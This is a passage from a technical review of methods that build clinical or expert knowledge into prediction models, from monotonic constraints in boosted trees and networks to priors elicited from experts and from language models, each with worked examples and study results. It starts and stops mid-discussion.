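On a heart disease dataset with 13 variables, two of them constrained, this design classified 94% of test cases correctly. A plain network with non-negative weights reached 89%, and a min-max network, a 1997 design that takes the maximum over several minima of linear functions, reached 75%. Every method compared enforces the direction, so these results do not show how the constraint affects accuracy relative to an unconstrained network. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes another design, which takes the minimum over several monotonic branches, and gives its own proof that the design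 can approximate a broad class of monotonic functions. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that earlier designs take a fixed list of inputs, whereas hospital patients are measured over time.

Developers can instead keep an ordinary network and penalise slopes in the wrong direction, for example with the term

λ Σₙ max(0, −∂f/∂xₙⱼ)²

which is zero wherever the prediction already rises with feature j. This is easy to add and leaves the network free to take any shape, but it guarantees nothing. Sartor and colleagues note that such penalties usually act only at the training cases, so the direction may fail elsewhere. As with the gradient penalty, the effect of a yes-or-no variable such as asthma can escape altogether, unless the penalty compares the predictions at 0 and 1 directly. Other programs can search a trained network for violations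 and certify that none exist, but the search can be prohibitively expensive.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether a blood test result is above 10, and assigns a number to each final group, called a leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. If every tree satisfies a monotonic constraint, so does the sum. *DISSOLVR* (2026) uses this property to constrain the effect of temperature in a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve.

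Within one tree, software can refuse any split on the constrained variable that would put the values of its two branches in the wrong order. Later splits can still create a leaf on the low side with a higher value than a leaf on the high side. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) explains how the program LightGBM prevented this at the time. If a split gave 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, LightGBM kept every later leaf on the left at or below the midpoint, 0.45, and every later leaf on the right at or above it.

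The midpoint rule guarantees that the prediction changes in the required direction, but it also forbids many trees that meet this requirement. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, the prediction must rise from left to right across a plane. The tree first splits the plane into a left half with value 0.3 and a right half with value 0.6, and then splits the right half into an upper part (0.5) and a lower part (0.8). Some points at the lower left have a true value of 0.7, but the midpoint rule caps their prediction at 0.45. A better rule caps the whole left half at 0.5, the smallest value on the right. The most exact rule compares each region only with the regions directly across from it, so the prediction at the lower left can go up to 0.8 and those points get their correct value of 0.7.

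The gain shrinks as more trees are added. On census records of 48,842 people, the best new method lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at the point where the loss was lowest, because later trees make up for much of what a crude rule prevents. The most exact rule also took up to twice as long in extreme cases.

Users can constrain a boosted model with a single setting. XGBoost and LightGBM both accept a list with 1, −1 or 0 for each variable, and scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* demonstrates the same option. XGBoost's developers warn that its faster tree-building methods can produce needlessly shallow trees under a constraint, because these methods consider few candidate splits and the constraint may rule out all of them. They suggest letting the software consider more splits.

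### Nine constraints on a prostate cancer model

The most detailed clinical test of monotonic constraints, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), used boosted trees to predict whether men would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The data came from the National Cancer Database, a US registry, and covered 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, of whom 74.9% survived ten years. The researchers dropped patients last seen alive before the ten years were up but kept those known to have died, so the group does not represent everyone treated. They wanted to study constraints, not to build a model for use.

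An unconstrained XGBoost model trained on 68,345 of the patients produced erratic curves. For example, predicted survival sometimes rose as tumour stage increased. It also sometimes rose with PSA, a blood protein that tends to increase with prostate cancer, and with one of the two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. These reversals occurred both where the data were dense and where they were sparse. A neural network trained on the same task also showed a reversal with stage, but of a different form.

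To find out which directions clinicians expect, Vallon and colleagues sent a survey to five of them. For each variable, it asked how an increase would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers kept the variables on which a majority agreed that the effect always has one direction, and then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine of the model's 23 variables remained, all expected to lower survival as they increase:

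- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses
- three separate stages, for the original tumour, spread to lymph nodes and distant spread, and an overall stage group
- the highest PSA level before treatment
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns

The constrained model followed all nine directions, and its AUC on 17,087 test patients was 0.77, the same as the unconstrained model's. To see whether this depended on the amount of training data, the researchers trained both models on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constrained models scored higher with 100 or 200 training patients. With 300 or more training patients, the two models' curves for AUC and average precision overlapped.

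The two models still differed despite their equal scores. Vallon and colleagues measured the distance between the models' predictions, how often the models ranked a pair of patients differently, and how much their attributions differed. All three differences were largest in the smallest samples and shrank as the samples grew, but levelled off above zero. This fits underspecification, and it suggests that none of the nine directions contradicted a strong pattern in the records, whereas the expected effect of asthma did in the pneumonia data. Vallon and colleagues compared performance only by AUC and average precision, so we cannot tell from the study whether the constraints changed calibration.

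The team then reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age, stage or PSA. Performance dropped significantly at every sample size, which shows that some constraints do harm an underspecified model's performance. But this was a severe test. A model whose predicted survival cannot fall with age can do little better than ignore age, so the reversal may have removed most of the information in nine important predictors at once. A single wrong constraint on a weak predictor might lower the score too little to notice. A lower score also doesn't prove that a constraint is wrong, as the asthma case illustrates.

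Vallon and colleagues link to no code of their own, but the constraints are standard XGBoost settings.

### Whether clinicians can recognise the constrained model

In a survey, experts state rules in advance. Vallon and colleagues also wanted to know whether clinicians could steer a risk model by choosing between two versions of it, as people do when they rate a chatbot's answers. To do this, clinicians must be able to recognise the better model from its predictions for individual patients.

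Six clinicians took part after watching a ten-minute video and answering questions to check that they understood the task. Each reviewed a separate set of 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one bar chart for the constrained model and one for the unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five variables that contributed most to that model's prediction, with the size and direction of each contribution. The contributions were calculated with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the separate variables. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed.

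The researchers picked conditions in which differences should be easy to find. They trained the models on only 400 patients, where the two versions scored alike but behaved differently. They drew nine pairs of models from the quarter with the largest SHAP distances among 150 pairs, and half of the patients from the quarter on whom a pair differed most.

Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was about 2.6 whichever model they chose.

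The main analysis tested whether the choice depended on how much the two models differed for the patient. It was a logistic regression with SHAP distance as the predictor and a separate term for each of the nine pairs of models. The coefficient on SHAP distance was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so each additional unit multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by e^0.2947, or about 1.34. One more unit would raise a share of 47.7% to about 55%.

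The coefficient indicates that clinicians chose the constrained model more often as the difference between the models grew. Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the difference is large. Because clinicians chose the constrained model just under half the time overall, the rising slope implies that they tended to choose the *unconstrained* model where the two were most alike. It does not establish that they chose the constrained model significantly more than half the time, even where the models differed most. The regression also has no term for the individual clinician, although each of the six made 36 choices, so one or two people with a consistent habit could influence the result.

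The bar charts may have made the task harder because each describes one patient at one value of a variable, and seeing a violation of monotonicity requires comparing predictions at several values. A bar showing that a patient's tumour stage lowers survival could come from either model. The clinicians who answered the survey had an easier task because they stated the direction directly.

### From a direction to a curve

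Clinicians sometimes know the shape of a variable's effect as well as its direction, for example that risk rises with dose but each extra unit adds less than the last. *ParamBoost* (2026) uses boosting to build a curve f for each variable from cubic polynomials, and lets the modeller fix the signs of the slope f′ and the curvature f″. Requiring a positive slope and negative curvature gives a curve that rises and gradually flattens.

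Claes and colleagues go further and let the expert write down a formula. Their method applies it to the network's partial dependence, the average prediction when one variable is set to a given value and the others keep their observed values:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, zᵢ)

Here x is the chosen value and zᵢ contains case i's values for all the other variables. To find the partial dependence at age 60, software sets every patient's age to 60, runs the model on all N altered records, and averages the predictions. Vallon and colleagues used such averages to inspect their models after training, while Claes and colleagues use them during training.

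1. The expert chooses a family of curves, such as g(x) = φ₀ ln(x) + φ₁. The numbers φ₀ and φ₁ may be known or unknown.
2. If they are unknown, software makes a first estimate by fitting g alone to the recorded outcomes.
3. The developer chooses M values of x at which to compare the network with the curve. These can be values observed in the training data or evenly spaced points across the variable's range.
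4. At each value, software computes the network's partial dependence and its squared distance from the curve.
5. Training adjusts the network to lower the combined loss

   (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ [PD(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ)]²

6. Where φ₀ and φ₁ are unknown, software also adjusts them, to bring the curve closer to the network's current partial dependence. The two adjustments alternate until training ends.

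The alternation matters because the first estimate of the curve can be poor. Fitting concrete strength to age alone, for example, ignores differences in cement content between old and young samples. As the network learns the effects of the other variables, its partial dependence becomes a better target for fitting the curve.

Each comparison requires a prediction for every case at every chosen value, so 100 cases and 50 values require 5,000 predictions. Averaging over a random subset of cases takes less computation but is less precise. Claes and colleagues choose λ by prediction error on validation data. This suits problems where the expert's curve matches the records, but not cases like asthma.

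### What the curve adds when data are scarce

Claes and colleagues tested the method on regression problems, where the output is a number and not a probability. None of the problems was medical. The simplest was the Friedman problem, a standard simulation:

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise

Five more inputs have no effect. The researchers trained networks on 300, 150 or 50 cases and supplied the true form of one part of the equation at a time. Supplying the sine term or the parabola in x₂ clearly helped. With 50 cases, an ordinary network's partial dependence on x₂ was a straight line, so the network had missed the parabola. Supplying the straight-line effects of x₃ and x₄ made almost no difference, because the network could learn them without help.

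In a second simulation with correlated inputs, steered networks trained on 50 cases predicted about as well as an ordinary network trained on 300. Two competing methods, which add an expert's formula to a separate learned model, were only slightly better than the ordinary network because the true effects in this simulation multiply each other. These methods did best on the Friedman problem, where the effects add together.

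The researchers drew 100, 50 or 25 training cases from each of two real datasets, in 20 different ways. In another test, they removed all cases above a cutoff from the training data and tested the networks only on cases above it.

| | Concrete | Inland waters |
|---|---|---|
| Cases available | 1,030 | 1,017,498 |
| Predicted quantity | Compressive strength | pH |
| Required average response | Logarithmic in age | Logarithmic in alkalinity |
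| Result without a cutoff | Lower error, especially with few cases; no gain with 100 | Lower error, especially with few cases |
| Cutoff in the further test | 15 days | 250 microequivalents per litre |
| Above the cutoff, curve applied at observed values | Some gain with 100 cases, worse than no steering with the fewest | Worst of the methods compared |
| Above the cutoff, curve applied at evenly spaced values | Much lower error than the ordinary network | Much lower error than the ordinary network |

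Comparing the network with the expert's curve only at observed values did poorly above the cutoff because nothing constrained the network there. If no training sample of concrete is older than 15 days, the loss never compares the network with the curve at 28 days. Evenly spaced points can cover the whole range up to a year, and using them brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. The predictions for old concrete then depend largely on the expert's formula, with no recorded outcomes to check it against. A clinical model could improve in the same way for patients older than nearly all those in its records, but only if the formula still holds for them.

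On the Friedman problem, no version estimated the curve accurately above x₂ = 0.75 when the researchers withheld cases above that cutoff, left the parabola's parameters unknown and trained on 50 cases. The parabola was the right form, but software had to estimate its parameters from cases below the cutoff. The result on inland waters deserves some caution because the alkalinity and pH values in that dataset are themselves estimates.

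### When the curve is wrong

Claes and colleagues introduced two deliberate errors into the expert's knowledge. On the Friedman problem, they replaced the sine term with a sum of waves that could approximate it closely but not exactly. Steering still improved the predictions and the partial dependence at every training size. With 50 cases, the substitute even outperformed the correct formula with unknown parameters, because the substitute's fixed frequencies left less to estimate from the data.

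On the concrete data, they replaced the logarithm of age with its square root. Both curves rise and flatten, but the square root flattens much more slowly. If the two agree at 7 and 28 days, the square root's increase from 7 days to a year is 2.2 times the logarithm's. Within the range of the training data, using the wrong curve cancelled the benefit of steering but made predictions no worse than an ordinary network's. Beyond 15 days, where there were no labels, steering with the wrong curve at evenly spaced points did almost as well as steering with the right one, and far better than no steering.

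Claes and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates errors as long as the expert's curve is a reasonable approximation, but their tests support this only for mild errors. The substitute waves could approximate the sine, and the square root had the right direction and roughly the right bend. A doctor who mistook a harmful exposure for a protective one would supply a curve with the wrong sign, which is closer to the reversed constraints that worsened the prostate model.

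### An average can hide opposite effects

Partial dependence is an average over cases, and a network can satisfy a requirement on the average while treating individual cases very differently. Consider the model

h = x₁(x₂ − 1)

where x₂ is 0, 1 or 2 for equal numbers of patients. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by −1 when x₂ is 0, by nothing when x₂ is 1, and by +1 when x₂ is 2. The average change is zero, so the partial dependence on x₁ is a flat line. An expert who required x₁ to have no effect would see a perfect match, although the model relies on x₁ for two-thirds of the patients.

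The same can happen when the required average effect is not zero. Suppose the expert wants asthma to raise the log odds of death by 0.5 on average. A network that raises them by 1 for three-quarters of patients and lowers them by 1 for the other quarter meets this requirement exactly, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For that quarter, asthma still appears protective. If these patients were the ones most likely to go straight to intensive care, the original error would remain for the patients for whom it matters most.

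Averaging also includes patients who could not exist. To compute the response to tumour stage, the software assigns the most advanced stage even to men whose other results indicate a small, early tumour. The network has no such cases in its training data, but its predictions for them count as much as any others. Claes and colleagues found no harm from this in their simulation with correlated inputs, and they attribute that result to having supplied the true algebraic form. They also suggest that the constraint could make a network use the intended variable instead of a correlated one. But clinicians rarely know an exact formula, and what they know often describes how real patients compare, including all the other differences that accompany a later stage.

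Constraining each case separately prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. In the model above, a monotonic constraint on x₁ would rule out the fall for patients with x₂ = 0, whatever the effect in other patients. Claes and colleagues propose extending their method similarly, to constrain each case's curve before averaging.

### Effects taken from published studies

The expert's number can also come from the medical literature. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a pooled effect size, such as an odds ratio (the factor by which an exposure multiplies the odds of a disease). In logistic regression, a researcher could use the pooled effect as a prior belief about one coefficient. A neural network has no single coefficient for an exposure, so *SEANN* (Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues, 2025) puts pooled effects into the loss instead. It accepts regression coefficients,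 odds ratios and risk ratios, and gives more weight to effects estimated from larger samples.

The constraint applies to each record. For an odds ratio, software can compare the network's prediction for a patient with its prediction for the same patient after one more unit of exposure. If the pooled odds ratio is 1.5, the log odds should rise by ln 1.5, or 0.41. A suitable penalty is

[log odds(x + 1, z) − log odds(x, z) − ln(OR)]²

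where x is the exposure, z stands for the patient's other variables, and OR is the pooled odds ratio. A network that raised the log odds too much for some patients and too little for others would incur a penalty for both groups, even if its average were exactly right. And unlike a monotonic constraint, which the asthma records could reduce to a flat line, the penalty pulls the network towards an effect of a particular size.

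The researchers first tested SEANN on data they had simulated, so they knew which effects were correct. It predicted new cases significantly better than a network without the pooled effects, and the relationships it learned were more plausible to an epidemiologist. In *An informed machine learning based environmental risk score for hypertension*, Guimbaud, Calabre and colleagues later applied the method to environmental risk factors in European adults.

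Real pooled effects are harder to use than simulated ones, partly because odds ratios depend on what a study adjusted for. For example, suppose an exposure triples the odds of a disease for everyone in two groups of equal size. If the risks without exposure are 10% and 50%, exposure raises them to 25% and 75%. The overall risk rises from 30% to 50%, an odds ratio of only 2.3. A study that did not adjust for group would report this lower figure, and a network forced to apply it to every record would underestimate the effect on every patient.

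Applying one pooled effect, such as an odds ratio, to every record assumes that the exposure affects all patients equally on that scale. If a drug helps some patients and harms others, a pooled effect near zero would push the network to predict almost no effect in either group. A constraint on the average effect would still allow the network to learn the difference, but a monotonic constraint would be wrong for one of the groups. Case-by-case constraints therefore suit knowledge that applies to every patient, such as the expectation that a more advanced tumour never improves survival. A pooled effect usually describes a population, and the studies behind it may share the bias in the hospital's own records. If asthmatic patients received prompt intensive care in all of those studies, the pooled odds ratio would also make asthma look protective.

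## Stating expert beliefs as probabilities and rules

SEANN gives a pooled effect more weight when it comes from a larger sample. A doctor relying on experience has no sample size to report, but can say how uncertain they are about a belief. Bayesian statistics uses that uncertainty to weight the belief. The expert states the belief as a probability distribution, called the prior, and combining it with the data gives a second distribution, the posterior.

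### From a belief to a prior

Few doctors think in regression coefficients, so statisticians ask about quantities that doctors can picture. Suppose a doctor believes that asthma raises the risk of death for pneumonia patients treated at home. Structured elicitation can turn this into a prior in four steps:

1. The statistician defines the quantity. Here it is the odds ratio for death at home between two patients who differ only in asthma.
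2. The doctor gives quantiles. The median is the value that the true odds ratio is as likely to exceed as to fall below, say 2. The quartiles divide each half again, say at 1.75 and 2.3.
3. Software fits a distribution. The logarithms of the three answers are 0.56, 0.69 and 0.83. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 fit well.
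4. The statistician converts the prior into predicted outcomes. If 10% of patients without asthma die at home, the prior gives a 95% probability that the figure for similar patients with asthma is between 13% and 25%. A doctor who finds 25% absurd can revise the quartiles.

The last step reveals problems that are hard to see when a prior is stated as coefficients. A standard deviation of 2, which may seem cautious, allows a risk anywhere from under 1% to 92%.

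*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) notes that experts need training in probability before they can answer such questions, which can cost too much where resources are scarce. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a standard protocol, comes with software and an online course. Even so, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) cites earlier findings that human experts can be overconfident, which makes their priors too narrow.

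### How data change the belief

If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the data give an estimate b with standard error e, the posterior mean is

(m/s² + b/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose a small study estimates the log odds ratio at 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. The doctor's prior has weight 1/0.2² = 25 and the study has weight 1/0.4² = 6.25. The posterior mean is (25 × 0.7 + 6.25 × 0.1)/31.25 = 0.58, an odds ratio of about 1.8, which is only slightly below the doctor's prior estimate of about 2.

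With a standard error of 0.05, the study's weight is 400 and the posterior mean falls to 57.5/425, or about 0.14, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.15. Reaching that standard error takes about 64 times as many patients, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

A prior is therefore useful when data are scarce, but it cannot correct the asthma error in a large dataset. The formula treats the gap between 0.7 and 0.1 as chance variation, so more records from the same hospitals would move the posterior closer to the wrong answer.

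A prior is also a penalty. The most probable coefficient θ is the one that minimises the total cross-entropy plus

(θ − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.2²)

The cross-entropy is a sum over patients, so it grows with every record while the penalty stays the same size. Most steering methods instead add their penalty to an average loss, so a fixed λ gives the penalty the same relative weight regardless of the number of records. This is the better choice when an expert knows that the records are biased.

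### Why network weights are the wrong place for a prior

In logistic regression, the doctor's prior applies directly to the coefficient for asthma. In a neural network, asthma enters every unit of the first layer through a separate weight, and whether a larger weight raises or lowers the predicted risk depends on the weights in later layers. Different sets of weights can also produce identical predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged, so a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. A doctor therefore cannot hold a meaningful belief about the weight on asthma in any particular unit.

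Developers often give every weight the same normal prior centred on zero. This prior contains no medical knowledge and is equivalent to the standard penalty used to reduce overfitting, such as the third term in Ross and colleagues' loss function.

Priors on functions describe the network's predictions rather than its weights. One approach starts with a Gaussian process, because an expert can judge its settings, such as how much risk varies with age and how abruptly it can change. Software then either adjusts the prior on the weights until networks drawn from it produce curves like those of the process, or penalises a network during training for curves that are improbable under the process. In another approach, the expert predicts outcomes for described patients, and software searches for a prior that reproduces those predictions.

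For asthma, a simple version adds this term to the total cross-entropy:

(1/N) Σᵢ [log odds(1, zᵢ) − log odds(0, zᵢ) − 0.7]² / (2 × 0.2²)

The two log odds are the network's predictions for patient i with and without asthma, and zᵢ holds the patient's other variables. This resembles SEANN's penalty, and the doctor's uncertainty sets its strength. Without the division by N, the doctor's single belief would count once for every patient, so no amount of data could outweigh it.

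### Asking a language model for the prior

Because elicitation takes a lot of an expert's time, several groups have asked language models, the programs behind chatbots, to supply priors. Capstick and colleagues have published code for a method that applies to linear and logistic regression, and they leave neural networks to future work. They write a description of the prediction task and have a language model rephrase each of its two parts ten times, which gives 100 combinations. For each combination, the language model returns a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The prior is a weighted mixture of the 100 normal distributions.

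They tested priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 against a plain prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on six datasets. One was synthetic, four were public medical datasets on heart disease, diabetes, hypothyroidism and breast cancer, and one was private, from sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia. The private one contained 371 days on which a urine test had confirmed or ruled out a urinary tract infection.

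On the private data, all three priors gave higher accuracy at every training size. With about 15 labelled days, the model matched the peak accuracy that the plain prior reached 220 days later in the study. That figure is partly a reconstruction, because the researchers trained on data from a later period, after they had added a sleep sensor. Results on the public data varied. GPT-3.5-turbo's prior for heart disease was no better than the plain one, because many of its answers were mean 0 and standard deviation 1. DeepSeek's prior for diabetes made predictions worse.

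Experts can also add knowledge in ordinary language. Capstick and colleagues added three sentences to the infection task, stating that previous infections, waking at night and frequent bathroom use all point to an infection. This raised the three coefficients, as intended. Accuracy improved only slightly because GPT-3.5-turbo had already given all three a positive effect.

A language model may have been trained on a public dataset or analyses of it. Capstick and colleagues checked for memorised data by giving GPT-3.5-turbo the start of each public file and prompting it to continue. It reproduced the opening rows of the heart disease and breast cancer files exactly, but it could not complete random rows from any file. They argue that memorised rows would matter little because they prompt the model only about coefficients. However, published coefficients for the same data could also have been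 in its training text. The private dataset is better evidence because no such analysis of it could have been in that text.

### What later audits found

Zou and Liu designed stricter tests, and their code is also public. They compared language-model priors with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, including some whose width is estimated from the data. The table shows average prediction error after training on 20 cases (lower is better). The language-model priors came from Claude Opus 4.7, except those for the New York data, which came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

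| Dataset | Plain prior | Best prior centred on zero | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, real outcomes | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The diabetes data are the same as in *AutoElicit*. The language-model prior lowers the error by 13% compared with the plain prior, but by less than 1% compared with the best standard prior. Much of the benefit in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from using a weak baseline. A few extreme test cases cause the large gap in the last row. The language-model prior did best on cases within the range of the training data.

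The 5.8% gain on the New York sales shrank to 2.2% with 50 training cases and disappeared by 100. These sales took place in May and June 2026, after the language model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. It could still have used general knowledge of what makes houses expensive, which a prior is meant to capture. When Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the plain prior every time. They also generated three problems from physical and economic formulas that they did not show to Gemini, which gave every relevant coefficient the right sign but often the wrong size.

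Across 18 further datasets chosen by a fixed rule, the language-model prior clearly reduced error on six, by up to 7.4%. It increased error by more than 5% on four others, and by as much as 57% on one of them. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

Rephrasing the question, as Capstick and colleagues do, also helps less than it seems to. Errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even between language models from different companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. A hundred rephrasings are therefore more like repeated answers from one expert than answers from a hundred experts. Zou and Liu attribute much of the shared error to answers that tend to reflect how strongly a variable is associated with the outcome by itself, whereas a regression coefficient measures its effect with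 the other variables held fixed. A human expert could easily confuse the two as well, which is why the first step of elicitation defines the quantity so carefully.

A language model's stated uncertainty is the least reliable part of its estimate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. On questions from a US health survey, the median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

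If the errors follow a normal distribution, 44% coverage means that the intervals are about 3.4 times too narrow. In the worked example, the prior's standard deviation should be 0.67 instead of 0.2, which would change the posterior mean after the small study from 0.58 to 0.26. Hobor and colleagues widened the intervals based on the errors on questions with known answers, but someone eliciting a prior for a new disease has no such answers. Zou and Liu keep the language model's mean and use the training data to set the width. In a test with deliberately wrong means, this reduced the damage to about a quarter of that caused by the plain prior.

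Clinical researchers are trying such priors. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) uses them to analyze the survival of patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) uses Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, a medical language model, to set priors for the rate of adverse events at each site of a prostate cancer trial.

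### Turning a logical rule into a loss

Some medical knowledge takes the form of a rule, such as "a patient with severe pneumonia has pneumonia". A network that predicts the two conditions separately can break this rule. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how probable it is that the outputs satisfy a rule if each output is an independent coin toss with the predicted probability:

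L = −log P(the rule holds)

Suppose the network predicts severe pneumonia with probability 0.6 and pneumonia with probability 0.5. Only severe pneumonia without pneumonia breaks the rule, and the probability of that combination is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The semantic loss is therefore −log(1 − 0.3), or 0.36. Raising the second prediction to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.06, but so does lowering the first to 0.12, so labels are needed to determine which prediction is wrong. Because the semantic loss uses no labels, it can also train the network on patients with unknown diagnoses. The amount of computation depends on the rule, and a rule over 20 outputs can involve about a million combinations.

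The semantic loss adds little when a rule links an input to the output. An example is the rule "if the patient has asthma, the patient is at high risk of death". Asthma is already known, so the loss for each asthmatic patient is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of death. This is the cross-entropy for a patient who died, so the rule has the same effect as adding a second copy of every asthmatic patient, labelled as a death and weighted by λ.

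Medical facts can also be built into the network's design. *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2020) describes a network that reads a patient's history in order and, at each event, looks up related diseases in a public graph of medical knowledge. On 554 patients with heart failure and 1,662 without, it outperformed other methods by about 1.5%.

### Adjusting a rule after training

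With a fixed λ, changing the strength of a rule means training again. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, propose a design called DeepCTRL that lets the user change it afterwards. One part of the network learns from the labels and another from the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much each part contributes to the prediction, and the same number weights the two losses:

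α L_rule + ρ(1 − α) L_task

The constant ρ keeps the losses on a similar scale. Training draws a new α for each batch of cases, usually close to 0 or 1, so the network learns to work with any value of α.

The medical test used 70,000 patient records, half of them from people with cardiovascular disease. The rule was that predicted risk should rise with systolic blood pressure. It was applied as a soft monotonic constraint. During training, software slightly raised the blood pressure value in a patient's record, ran the network again, and penalised any fall in the prediction.

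Seo and colleagues then mixed patients who fitted the usual pattern (high blood pressure with disease, or low blood pressure without) with patients who did not, creating some populations in which the rule was more useful than in others. On the population used for training, the rule increased the error at every strength. On a new population in which most patients fitted the pattern, the error fell steadily as α rose to 1. On another new population, the error was lowest when α was about 0.5.

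One trained network could thus adapt to different populations, but the researchers had sorted patients by their outcomes, and the differences between real hospitals are less clear-cut. A hospital would also need outcomes for some of its own patients to find the α with the lowest error. A high α also doesn't guarantee that predictions will follow the rule. In an experiment on a swinging pendulum, at the α where over 90% of validation predictions satisfied a law of physics, only 80% of test predictions did. A fixed penalty tuned to the same target did worse, at 72%.

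### Clinicians rate the rules a model has learned

The methods so far require experts to think of the rules. In expert-augmented machine learning, introduced by Efstathios Gennatas and colleagues in 2020, experts instead assess rules extracted from a trained model. The researchers took 126 rules from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, each defining a group of patients, and asked 15 clinicians whether each group was at higher or lower risk than patients overall. The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. By examining the rules with the greatest disagreement, the researchers found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder. Filtering out disputed rules improved predictions on new data.

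In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. Their model predicted whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. The data covered 1,436 periods of ventilation in two intensive care units, and they trained the model only on data from the first unit. They fitted boosted trees, converted the branches into 96 rules, and cut these to 46 with a regression method that drops uninformative terms.

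The panel consisted of 12 senior doctors, 7 doctors in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists. For each rule, they compared the group's typical values with those of all patients and rated its chance of success on a five-point scale. The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the success rate in the records, and calculated

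disagreement = (model's rank − clinicians' rank) / standard deviation of the ratings

The division gives more weight to disputes in which the clinicians agree with one another. A soft version of the method then shrinks the coefficients of disputed rules, and a hard version removes the most disputed rules.

One rule described less sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. None of them had come off it successfully in the training data, so the model ranked the group last. The clinicians, who recognised that a rate of zero would not hold elsewhere, ranked it near the top. The success rate turned out to be 20% in the first unit's test data and 40% in the second unit.

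On test patients from the first unit, the AUC was 0.817 without the ratings and 0.814 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second unit, it rose from 0.791 to 0.799 with the ratings (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.002 to 0.013). This would be expected if the clinicians had removed quirks of the first unit, but the gain is small, with about seven more pairs of patients in every thousand ranked correctly. These results are also from the best of seven versions, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

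Such a survey might miss the asthma error, depending on how clinicians read the question. If asked whether asthmatic patients die more often, a doctor thinking of the disease would say yes, and the rule would go to the top of the list. A doctor who remembers that these patients go straight to intensive care might correctly say no, and the survey would not flag the rule. The survey would have to ask about risk *without* special treatment. Even then, shrinking or removing the rule would only weaken the false protective effect, as a monotonic constraint does when it produces a flat response.

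The number of rules limits the method too. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a warning system for intensive care that began with 3,198 rules and still had 389 when experts began choosing among them. Rating all 389 would take each clinician almost three hours at the pace of Digitale's panel.

### One doctor's objections to a readmission model

An expert can also reject a rule and give a reason. Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, tested this on a model that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. The model is a set of unordered rules, so removing one has little effect on what the others mean. In each piece of feedback, the expert asks to remove a rule because a particular variable is irrelevant. Software then deletes the rule and searches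 the data for the best replacement that does not use that variable.

*Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025) used records from Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, dated January 2011 to January 2020. The researchers trained a model on 9,737 patients with 550 variables and tested it on 2,435. About 7% of patients were readmitted to the ICU. The model had only five rules, plus a default for everyone else, and an AUC of 0.705. One expert from the hospital reviewed it and objected to two rules, which the researchers replaced in separate tests.

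| | First objection | Second objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected variable | Number of platelet tests in the first 24 hours | Average white blood cell count in the last 24 hours |
| Variable in the new rule | Number of white blood cell tests in the first 24 hours | No test for CRP, a marker of inflammation, in the last 24 hours |
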